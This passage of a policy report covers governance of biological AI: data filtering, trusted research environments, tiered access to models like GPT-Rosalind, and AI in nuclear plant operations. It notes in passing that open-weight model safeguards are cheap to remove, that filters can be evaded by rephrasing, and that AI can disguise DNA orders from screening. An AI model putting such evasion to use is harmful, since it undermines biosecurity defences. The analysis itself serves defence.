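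*The time window before biological AI spreads* attributes Evo 2's weakness to the missing data. This is plausible, but nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with that data, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their team, from AISI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, ran the comparison on another family of models, ESM-2. They trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins, keeping the amount of training the same.

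One test asked the models to rank changes to a protein by their effect, with a score of 1 for a perfect ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the viral data and by 0.071 without it. On other proteins, the two versions improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. Leaving out the viral data therefore weakened the models on viral proteins, as the researchers intended, with almost no effect on their performance on other proteins.

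However, one virus family accounted for most of the average loss, and two others showed almost none. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, and their tests measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

Excluding data also has a drawback. The National Academies note that the best AI systems use all the data available, so a developer who leaves some out may fall behind. The loss is mostly confined to viruses, so it affects the people who study them, including vaccine researchers.

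Later training on the withheld data improved some of Evo 2's abilities with viruses and restored almost all of what the ESM-2 models had lost. Filtering therefore can't offer lasting protection if anyone can download the missing data. This undermines a justification for releasing model weights openly that, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some developers have used. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data would make open release safer, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to either the data or the models.

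A model might still gain dangerous abilities from data that nobody restricts. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that an ability depends on closely related data, and they acknowledge that their levels would need revision if models can generalise well from large amounts of less sensitive data. The ESM-2 experiments give this assumption some support. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the models mostly got worse at those families alone, so they weren't using related viruses to make up for the missing data. But further training on permitted data improved the filtered models' predictions about viral proteins.

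These experiments also leave the upper levels largely untested. Maiwald and colleagues removed protein sequences, which resemble the data at level 1, whereas levels 3 and 4 mainly restrict functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues think functional data are especially important because a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genes alone. But they also mention several models that predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, so the assumption behind the strictest controls still needs testing.

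### May a trained model leave?

Suppose the vaccine scientist trains a model on level 3 data and wants to publish it. A model with 3 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 6-gigabyte file. The file can hold up to 48 billion bits, compared with about 10 bits for one of the laboratory's counts, so a dishonest researcher could hide an entire dataset in its weights.

An honest researcher might also take data out by accident in a trained model, because models can memorise parts of their training data. Someone with the model may then be able to recover a record, or at least work out that it was in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) found measurable memorisation in every type of DNA model it tested after additional training on a smaller dataset. The memorisation showed up in different ways in different types, so a model that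 passes one test for it may fail another.

An output checker can't find memorised data by reading a model's file. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) explains that most models are too complex to check manually, and that seeing nothing sensitive in a model is not evidence that it is safe. It also found that TREs lacked mature methods for checking models.

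Two British projects set out to fill this gap. GRAIMatter produced recommendations, published as DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022), and SACRO developed tools to help people check research results. Both contributed to SACRO-ML, free software described in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022). The software checks a model at two stages.

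Before training, SACRO-ML warns researchers about risky settings. A decision tree, for example, sorts records into groups by applying a series of tests, and the usual software allows a group to contain just one patient. A trusted research environment (TRE) can set a higher minimum, which SACRO-ML will apply. This saves researchers from spending days training a model that the TRE would refuse to release.

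SACRO-ML runs attacks on the model after it has been trained. One is designed to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Another takes a record with one missing value and uses the model to fill it in. Suppose this works for 12 per cent of the training records but only 4 per cent of records the model has never seen. The ratio of the two rates is 3, and anything above 1 suggests the model is leaking information about its training data. Some attacks assume that the attacker knows more than a real one would, because a TRE can't control which new attacks people invent after a model's release.

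More recent work covers how a TRE should organise these checks. Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, sort projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe a leak could be, and recommend running attacks on models before releasing them. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, developed a risk assessment through workshops with researchers, data owners and the public. However, there are few people to do the checking, which *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes as very much a specialist activity.

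Even perfect privacy checks would miss the main danger of a pathogen model. Any useful model learns general patterns, so SACRO-ML doesn't count them as a leak and compares training records with unseen ones. A model trained on dangerous viruses could memorise nothing, pass with a ratio of exactly 1, and still help someone make a virus more harmful. Differential privacy has the same weakness, because a model can satisfy it and still learn those patterns.

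Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose that TREs ban the export of raw weights from models trained on high-hazard data, presumably levels 3 and 4, the levels that require a TRE. For other models, the TRE could require safety tests before release and agreed safeguards afterwards.

The ban would make research harder to check. Smith and colleagues warn that other scientists can't reproduce a result if the model can't leave the TRE. A partial solution is to let other approved researchers test the model there. People who only need its predictions could use it through a few approved functions, as with the laboratory's tool, as long as those predictions were safe to release.

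### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write and regularly revisit the rules that assign each dataset to a level. Past American rules have often required scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", and two careful people can disagree about that. The board would instead specify which viral families, types of measurement and amounts of data belong at each level.

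The lead scientist on a project would choose a level before collecting any data, ideally using a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the choice by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal decisions to an independent body.

The deadline and the right of appeal are responses to problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Its committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and it is difficult or impossible to appeal. The NIH also pays for much of the research it oversees, which is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues want a separate board. Another is that many earlier rules applied only to scientists with government grants, whereas the board's would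 also cover private companies.

If Congress is slow to act, the NIH could issue a first version of the rules, as it did with early rules on genetic engineering. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules. Otherwise a laboratory could do the same experiment abroad and publish the data for anyone in the world to download.

### Lifting the rules in an outbreak

Bloomfield and colleagues would remove the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. Doctors and vaccine developers need such data quickly, and waiting for a committee could lead to deaths.

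It is hard to tell when an outbreak has become significant. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the proposal to early 2020. Scientists openly published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and within weeks researchers around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells. Vaccine makers used this work to choose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. According to the article, much of the early research would probably have been at level 3 or 4, so a panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

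The article supports the levels overall but calls for an exemption that doesn't depend on slow deliberation. The board could, for instance, agree in advance that restrictions end automatically when a new human virus appears in a certain number of countries. A low threshold would avoid delays, but it would sometimes release data about a virus that soon died out, and nobody could recall the data afterward. A compromise would be to give vaccine developers and public health laboratories immediate access through the TRE and delay full release until the threat is clearer. This would work only if the TRE already had the capacity to serve them.

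### Costs and objections

TREs are expensive, and their funding can fail. OpenSAFELY has been unable to offer research access to Optum's data since at least January 2026, because Optum and NHS England have not agreed on funding. OpenSAFELY says the closure is temporary. A scientist whose data exist only in a TRE would have to stop work during such a dispute.

A TRE for training AI models also needs many graphics processors behind the same barriers as the data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that existing TREs have been shown to handle health research at scale, but have not been shown to handle large AI training runs. Maiwald and colleagues used a British national supercomputer to train models that were small by commercial standards, and few universities could provide a secure version of such a machine. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest special computing clusters or partnerships with large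 cloud companies. They also want Congress to pay for a shared TRE that small laboratories could use, with user fees helping to cover its running costs.

Many scientists have a more basic objection, that open data speed up discovery and let others check results. Bloomfield and colleagues largely agree, which is why they leave most data at level 0. Yet the restrictions could still cover most of the work of scientists who study dangerous viruses. Poorer institutions might suffer most, since they have fewer staff to handle applications. In a companion article in *Science*, quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), some of the same researchers say governments should ensure that biosecurity rules don't exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries. A shared TRE would help with computing, but somebody would also have to pay for training and support. OpenSAFELY pairs each new external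 user with an experienced researcher.

Academic promotion adds to the problem. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who sits on promotion committees, says that these committees took years to start crediting open software and would probably give little credit for a tool released under managed access. They might also give little credit for a dataset that colleagues can use only in a TRE. Universities could change this by counting approved uses of a restricted dataset the way they count citations.

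Controlled access can also make more data available. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American biological data are already in separate collections that don't work well together, and proposes connecting them through managed access. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* likewise treats secure, tiered sharing as a way to support innovation. This argument is strongest for data that their owners now keep to themselves, and offers little to a scientist who would otherwise have published everything.

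### Has anyone adopted the levels?

No government or research funder is known to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels as of October 2026. Chan and colleagues still described them as a proposal in September. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the levels, but Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed data controls at a conference, and that the levels are an attempt to design those controls.

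The idea is still under discussion in Washington policy circles. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), includes recommendations on governing biological data. The US government's new policy on high-risk research instead requires researchers, institutions and agencies to assess the most dangerous projects before the government awards public money, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This could stop some dangerous data from being created, but a review tied to public funding would miss privately funded work, which Bloomfield and colleagues wanted their rules to cover.

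## Who may use which biological AI tools?

Keeping dangerous data in a TRE achieves little if anyone can download a model trained on them. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that biological AI tools are a condensed form of their training data. Carter and Butchello's framework, which NTI published in January 2026, therefore sets conditions for using the tools themselves.

### Four risk levels and two kinds of access

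The framework gives each tool a risk level from 1 to 4, much as the Biosecurity Data Levels do for datasets. It then distinguishes between giving users the full model (code, training data and weights) and giving them only an API.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
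| 3 (medium) | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4 (high) | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs the tool | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool |

Each condition adds checks to the one before it. To identify a user, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. A user who must have a reason for access also completes a phone call, video call or ID check, shows some link to the scientific community, such as publications, and takes training on misuse if a course exists. For a specific project, the developer also reviews documents such as a grant award and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. Above level 1, users of a hosted tool therefore go through one less step of vetting.

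The levels are less precise than the table suggests. There is no standard way to measure how much a biological tool could help an attacker, and many of the organisations in Carter and Butchello's case studies judged their own tools with little guidance, so two developers could put similar tools at different levels. For risky orders, DNA makers vet customers more strictly than the framework requires even at level 4, and often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval. This difference makes some sense because DNA makers ship physical material, while AI tools supply only information.

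### A medium-risk tool

Carter and Butchello's example for level 3 is a model that designs new versions of a virus commonly used to deliver gene therapy, so that a patient's existing immunity doesn't block the treatment. The ability to evade immunity would be worrying in a dangerous virus, but the model is unlikely to work on other viruses.

Suppose a gene-therapy researcher at a small university wants to try a biological AI model. If the developer hosts the model, she needs only a working university email address and an affiliation that the developer can confirm. If she wants the weights, perhaps to train the model further on her own results, the developer also calls her or checks her ID, looks at her publications and asks why she needs the tool. Her licence should forbid her to share the model. Carter and Butchello suggest a signed agreement, since people often click through terms without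 reading them.

Suppose the developer trains a new version on fresh laboratory measurements from many dangerous viruses, which moves it to level 4. The researcher would need to pass the ID check and give a reason just to use the API. To get the weights, she would have to document a project that requires them. These requirements are stricter because wrongly giving her access could now do more harm, even though she and her work haven't changed.

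Developers can also release only part of a model. The code alone may be enough for a journal's reviewers to judge a new method. Releasing the training data as well is riskier, because anyone with enough computing power can then rebuild the model. Withholding the trained model then offers protection only as long as training remains too expensive for most people.

### Why an API can be open to more people

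A developer that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, refuse requests and close the account of a user it no longer trusts. The developer can't do any of this once someone has downloaded the weights.

Hosting also lets the developer respond to how people use a tool. If a user of a general protein-design tool asks for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, the host can hold the request and ask about the project. It can require further checks on people who send unusually many requests, and supervise any extra training it lets users do. A few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said even basic identity checks could keep out automated programs, including language models that use other tools. Many of these methods still need development, however, and poor monitoring removes the main reason for vetting users less strictly.

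An API can also help honest users. Many biologists don't have the computers or the technical skill to run a large model, so a free download may be useless to them. A hosted version provides the computers and a simple interface. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through a server, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Commercial interests, as well as safety, can influence such a rule.

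### What current programmes restrict

Programmes differ greatly in which of the four restrictions they apply. The model in the last row, at a US national laboratory that Carter and Butchello studied, comes closest to the hypothetical laboratory's tool.

| Programme | Who may use it | Where it runs | Functions | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind, including Rosalind Biodefense | Approved organisations and the staff they choose | OpenAI's servers | Open generation, with some refusals | Any answer that OpenAI's safeguards allow |
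| AlphaFold 3 server | Anyone | Google DeepMind's servers | Predicting molecular structures | The predictions |
| CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine (planned) | Users vetted according to risk | Undecided, with data in several places | Undecided | Undecided, though an AI monitor may flag risks |
| Microsoft and IBBIS release | Vetted users, in tiers | Probably the user's own computers | Anything the files make possible | The files themselves |
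| National laboratory's epidemic model | US federal agencies | The laboratory's computers | Scenarios that agencies request | Briefings by staff |

The national laboratory's model predicts how an epidemic would spread in the United States. Its developers consider it sensitive because it includes detailed information about American geography and population. When an agency asks about a scenario, the staff run the model and explain the results in a series of briefings, so the agency never handles the model itself. The process is slow because each run takes a lot of computing. Few journals will publish the results, because other scientists can't examine the model.

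**GPT-Rosalind** is a family of OpenAI language models for life-science research. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for selected US business customers and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* form for the earlier trial period required legitimate research with a clear public benefit, a named person accountable for safety, and controls against misuse by insiders. The person applying also had to pass a government ID check.

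OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers of access. Discovery is for everyday work, such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. Research is for frontier biology and requires separate approval. In both tiers, only authorised staff may use the model, and only for internal work. OpenAI mostly vets the organisation, which then decides which of its scientists get an account. OpenAI has a separate scheme for vetted organisations that want to use its general models for biology.

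The latest version, which OpenAI described on 30 October in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), depends heavily on this vetting. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training. The two differ in which requests they refuse and who may use them. On a test of risky biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions and Astra 29.2 per cent. GPT-Rosalind-6 also got more answers right, 78.3 per cent compared with 63.3 per cent.

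Approved scientists therefore get more help from the same underlying model, and so would anyone who stole one of their accounts. OpenAI still uses some refusals alongside vetting. The previous GPT-Rosalind refused only 1.8 per cent of the questions, but Infobae reports that the new one still rejects requests to make biological weapons.

OpenAI vets GPT-Rosalind's users but keeps open generation, so scientists can ask the model for anything, including a plan for an experiment. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's results before those results influence an experiment, a publication or a major decision. This review may catch an honest scientist's mistake, but it does little against deliberate misuse because the user has already seen the answer. OpenAI also advises customers to keep large datasets in their own storage and have the model run targeted analyses on them. Anything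 the model reads still goes to OpenAI, so the hypothetical laboratory can't use the model on its records.

Through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, OpenAI has paid since May 2026 for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind in building defences such as early-warning systems for outbreaks. It has also offered the model to selected US government and allied partners. One of the first developers, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is testing the model for screening DNA orders. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes no list of approved functions and no output check, so the programme mainly widens access to the same open-ended model.

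OpenAI sets the conditions for access itself. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reports that President Trump had just postponed an order that would have set up a government review of the most powerful models before release. A company could therefore loosen its vetting when a competitor does, without needing approval from any public body.

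The UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and will try to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind will work with the lab and look to provide trusted access to its leading Gemini models and specialised science models.

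These are statements of intent. The newspaper gives no rules for who would qualify, where the models would run or what users could ask them. It mentions Anthropic's commitment to the lab but no terms for biologists who want to use its models. DeepMind's plan implies some vetting, but there is no evidence yet that the lab, or either company's part in it, would have the other three restrictions.

**CEPI's platform.** The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is designing an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. It would connect data and tools for every stage from spotting a pathogen to getting a vaccine approved, and AI agents would carry out multi-step tasks. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen promise stricter checks for riskier data and tools. They also plan a federated design,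 which generally means that data stay with the organisations that hold them, and may add a separate AI agent to watch for signs of misuse.

Technical development is only beginning, and Carter and Olsen expect the details to change. The choice of functions will be especially important, because an agent with many tools can combine harmless ones into something dangerous. CEPI is working with RAND, a US research organisation, to identify ways people might misuse the platform.

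Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) set up tiered access to material from a study of DNA screening. The study tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences well enough to get them past the software that checks DNA orders. The team decided against releasing everything openly because some of the data and tools could help people evade or probe that software.

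Carter and Butchello also describe an unnamed organisation whose case closely resembles this release. It was considering tiers based on whether it had verified a user's identity, whether the user had a link to the life sciences, and whether they gave a reasonable explanation for wanting the material. Users would also sign an agreement whose terms depended on what they received. If they receive copies of the files, however, the agreement is the main thing stopping them from sharing the material or using it for something else.

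### The case for vetting scientists

Most AI providers screen requests and answers for dangerous content. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that this works badly in biology. Users can evade a keyword filter by rephrasing. Software that compares a sequence with known pathogens will miss a design that doesn't resemble any of them, and many biological tools produce new designs. Current methods can't reliably predict whether an unfamiliar sequence is harmful.

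They propose copying banks, which face a similar problem. A bank often can't tell from a single payment whether the money is criminal, so it verifies its customers and looks for suspicious patterns over time. Their system for biological AI has three parts:

1. A scientist applies through her university, company or research institute, which confirms who she is and vouches for her work. The host of the tool decides which institutions it trusts.
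2. Software compares the tool's outputs with known hazards. A match can lead to a pause and a review by a person.
3. The host looks for behaviour over weeks or months that doesn't fit the scientist's stated purpose. A person makes any decision to suspend her.

The second part is still a content filter, but the first part makes it more useful. Suppose two scientists generate sequences that resemble parts of an influenza virus. One has said she is developing a flu vaccine, so a reviewer can quickly let her continue. The other has said he studies mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy, so the reviewer would need him to explain why he generated the sequences. A filter that checked only the sequences would have to treat both scientists the same way.

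Institutions would also have a reason to be careful, because a host could cut off any that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share lists of people and institutions that have lost access, so that they can't move to another tool. A mistake would then seriously harm an innocent scientist, and the proposal leaves each host to handle appeals.

The argument against relying on filters is strong, but the evidence that vetting would work is much weaker because it rests largely on the comparison with banks. Banks have shown that millions of people will tolerate identity checks, but not how many dangerous biologists such checks would catch. Feldman and colleagues accept that hosts would have to learn by trial and error when an unusual pattern deserves a review. Real attempts at misuse are presumably rare, so hosts would have few cases to learn from.

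### Bias, fear, cost and delay

Vetting can easily favour people who already have advantages. Carter and Butchello report that the usual signs of legitimacy disadvantage newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A researcher at a two-year-old institute in a poorer country may be just as honest as one at a famous university but have neither the institutional email address nor the page of publications. Relying on institutions to vouch for people could make this worse. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider, but this helps only researchers who have contacts at such an institution.

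Flexible criteria would help, as would having a person who can consider unusual applications. At a CEPI workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, participants said that decisions about whom to trust should consider local circumstances, and that the bodies overseeing those decisions should be transparent and representative. CEPI has not yet decided how its own platform would do this.

OpenAI has removed some of the practical barriers. It offers a managed workspace to qualified organisations without an Enterprise account (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*), and in October it announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). But only laboratories at US universities can apply for the academic plan. A university laboratory in Nairobi would have to use the route for institutions and pay for access itself, unless it qualified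 for sponsorship through Rosalind Biodefense.

Some scientists may also be afraid to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that a record of someone's research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign scientists might distrust a platform run by the US government for similar reasons. Monitoring adds to the problem because a scientist's questions can reveal unpublished ideas. A few participants in the project also suggested linking monitoring to law enforcement where warranted. A host could store names separately from questions and let reviewers connect them only after a warning. That would limit casual snooping, but scientists would still have to trust the host.

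Managing access is hardest for small developers. Checking email addresses takes little work, but somebody has to keep doing it after the student who built the tool has left. Levels 3 and 4 require trained staff, and an API needs computers for as long as people use it. A national laboratory can pay for these much more easily than a university team with a three-year grant. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms and free or cheap computing for developers who manage access properly, but the platforms would also be expensive to set up and run.

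Delays in access matter most during an outbreak. The vaccine researchers who waited several weeks for AlphaFold 3 were working on mpox, and others may face the same wait when working on a faster-moving disease. Access can also come quickly. Buntz reports that the World Health Organization declared an Ebola outbreak in central Africa an international emergency on 17 May 2026. On 29 May, OpenAI announced that it was extending GPT-Rosalind to CEPI for work on outbreaks including this one.

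That is a good sign, but CEPI is well known and easy to vet. A provincial hospital that finds the first cases of a new disease may have no account and nobody to vouch for it. Hosts could reduce the delay by publishing clear criteria and approving public-health laboratories before an outbreak. CEPI plans to define its criteria in advance, which should help if it also has the staff to handle a sudden rush of applications.

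### What open-weight models make possible

Vetting users can't restrict access to a model that people can already download. RAND tested several open-weight models, whose weights are public. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, says they were quite comparable in capability to the leading hosted models. Removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. Someone OpenAI turns away may therefore be able to get similar help from an open-weight model.

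This finding considerably weakens the case for access limits, but hosted models may still be better at the hardest tasks, and keeping the best tools away from attackers could give defences time to improve. Many specialised biological tools are open too, including most of those classed as potentially dangerous in the analysis that Chan and colleagues cite. Developers can restrict only the next versions of these open tools. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the US government use export controls or conditions on research funding to keep the most capable biological models hosted. They expect this to slow the spread of such models but not stop it.

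Guerra points out that an attacker with a model's answer would still have to obtain materials, make and test a biological agent, and release it. Researchers find it very hard to measure how much AI helps across that whole process, so RAND's tests cover only particular steps. They show that someone can get potentially harmful information from an open model, but not that the person could use it.

RAND's August 2026 report, which Guerra discusses in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), proposes combining four kinds of defence. Managed access and stronger safeguards limit dangerous information. Screening DNA orders makes materials harder to get. Monitoring can detect misuse early. The ability to respond quickly to an attack and identify who was responsible may deter people from attempting one.

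Controls on materials are the most useful complement to access limits because they apply whichever model an attacker has used. SecureDNA, for example, checks a DNA order without knowing how the customer designed it. But some DNA makers may not screen their orders, and the study by Microsoft and IBBIS was a warning that AI could help disguise dangerous orders. Feldman and colleagues therefore want controls on both the design tools and the DNA makers.

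If access limits stopped half of all would-be attackers and DNA screening stopped half of the rest, only a quarter would get past both. In practice the two defences would stop many of the same people, because those who can get around one can often get around the other. The combination works much better against people with few skills and little money than against a well-equipped organisation.

### Whom access limits can stop

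A person acting alone, with no scientific job and little technical skill, is the easiest to stop. They would probably fail an affiliation check and might struggle to run a large model themselves. Feldman and colleagues also expect their system to deter mainly lone actors. Someone who can run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards is much harder to stop, because access limits deny them only the tools that remain closed.

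An insider at a respected institution would pass every check honestly. They could do real research with a tool while slowly learning what can and can't be got out of it. Monitoring and good audit records might eventually expose a change in their behaviour, but a patient insider can keep each request close to their normal work. A list of approved functions would limit them more than vetting does, because it also applies to people the host trusts. GPT-Rosalind has no such list, so OpenAI must rely on refusals, monitoring and the insider's own employer.

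A government could go further and set up an institute with a plausible purpose, a website and real scientists, then apply for access like anyone else. Feldman and colleagues note that financial investigators have ways to find out who is behind a complicated company, and hosts could learn from them. But a government with its own laboratories and computers doesn't need to apply, because it can train a model on data it already has.

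## What may AI do in nuclear plants and other critical infrastructure?

The main danger discussed so far is that information gets out. At a power station or waterworks, an AI system can also do harm by being wrong, because its output may end up moving a valve or opening a breaker. Nuclear operators have mostly kept AI away from the controls and used it for paperwork instead. This rules out some of the worst accidents, but critics argue that the paperwork also helps keep a reactor safe.

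### How OT differs from office computing

Operators of OT put availability first because a failure may cause a tank to overflow or a town to lose its electricity, whereas people usually lose time or data when an office computer fails. A nuclear plant typically runs for a year and a half or longer between refuelling stops, and it can't shut down every time a software company finds a bug, the way a shop can take its website offline for an hour to install an update.

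OT equipment also stays in service for decades. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies warn that older equipment often lacks the computing power and standard data formats that AI needs. They add that AI may be too slow for some processes. A controller may have to react within a few thousandths of a second, while the language model in the healthcare deployment described earlier took at least half a second to respond.

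Plants also keep their safety systems separate from ordinary control. Suppose a controller holds a tank at 80 degrees, and a separate device with its own sensor and wiring cuts the heating at 95. If an AI tool gives the controller a bad setting, the safety device still works. The separation is weaker if the same tool also schedules tests of the safety device, because a fault in the tool could then affect both.

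### Four roles for AI

Engineers often describe plant networks with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the equipment on the plant floor up to the company's offices. The four main roles for AI correspond roughly to these levels, although anomaly detection can happen anywhere from level 1 to level 3.

| Level | What is there | Typical AI role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Document search | Finding an earlier repair in the records |
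| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, and stored sensor data | Advice to operators | Recommending which pump to service next |
| 2 | Control-room screens and supervision of one process | Anomaly detection | Warning that a bearing is getting hot |
| 1 | Local controllers | Direct control | Sharing the load between two pumps |
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | None, but this level supplies data | Temperature readings |

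According to CISA and its partners, predictive models, which are usually narrow, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

The nuclear industry has long been interested in anomaly detection because manual maintenance programmes are expensive. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines how machine learning and better sensors could help plants test safety-related equipment, using the pumps that circulate a reactor's coolant as its example. Besides wasting inspections on false alarms, such a system could fail to flag a worn pump and leave it in service.

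Some boiling water reactors use ThermalLimits.ai for advice on how close the fuel will come to its heat limits. The tool's developer, Blue Wave AI Labs, and two operators won an innovation award for it from the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025). The award shows industry interest, but it isn't a published test of the tool's forecasts.

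Direct control is the least developed role for AI in nuclear power. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia are working on PROMETHEUS, a demonstration of an autonomous reactor that AI would run. Outside nuclear power, some industrial controllers already run small predictive models for jobs such as balancing loads.

The Purdue model shows which computers can reach which equipment, but not how people act on a tool's output. A search tool at level 5 has no connection to a valve at level 0, but if it gives an engineer the wrong procedure, the engineer could close the valve by hand.

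### The 2025 guidance

The nine agencies, from seven countries, published their voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. They advise operators to ask first whether an established tool would do the job, since AI adds complexity and gives attackers more targets.

They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology (OT). A model can invent a plausible answer or reading, and operators may act on it. This position does not rule out using a model to find the right page of a manual, but finding information can be hard to separate from making a decision, because an operator who asks what the manual says about an alarm will probably do what the answer suggests.

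The agencies prefer a push-based design for data, like the one described earlier, which gives the AI system no standing connection into the plant. The exported data also need protection. Network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents can help an attacker for years. Sensor readings lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them long after the plant would have deleted the readings.

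The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does change control settings, they suggest safety thresholds, comparisons with other sensors, and points at which a person must intervene. They also want the log to record the AI under its own identity, so investigators can tell its actions apart from those of staff or other machines.

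Vendors complicate this because some OT devices now arrive with AI built in, and the AI may need an internet connection. An operator could therefore acquire an AI system, and a new route into the plant, by replacing a worn-out controller. The agencies advise operators to demand contracts that:

- list the AI features and say where the models run
- limit what the vendor may do with plant data
- require the vendor to report signs that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action
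- let the operator switch AI features off

They also suggest asking whether the product can work on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

If the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before they switch. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills needed for manual operation. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

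### Too many false alarms

The guidance includes a fictional plan for an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The plan aims to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. It also requires false alarms to be rare, so that staff don't tire of them. The plan names premature replacement of equipment as the risk, but an operator would also have to consider failures that the system misses.

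False alarms are hard to avoid when failures are rare. Suppose a water company monitors 1,000 pumps, of which ten will fail next month. Its model catches nine of the ten but also flags 5 per cent of the 990 healthy pumps, or about 50. The company gets about 59 warnings, of which nine are real. A maintenance team that finds nothing wrong on about five visits out of six may start to ignore the warnings.

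The agencies therefore tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. An accuracy figure of 90 per cent would be a poor guide for the water company. Before relying on the model, the company could test it on last year's pump records and count the wasted visits for each real fault.

### NIVA and the industry's documents

Nuclear plants produce a lot of paperwork. The licence renewal application for California's Diablo Canyon plant ran to 3,000 pages, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers new era nuclear AI*. Engineers also need to find reports of what went wrong at other plants, and those reports may describe a problem in different words from their own.

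In August 2026, Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, NIVA, available to US plants. It worked with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as a way for operators to get through masses of documents and make better-informed decisions.

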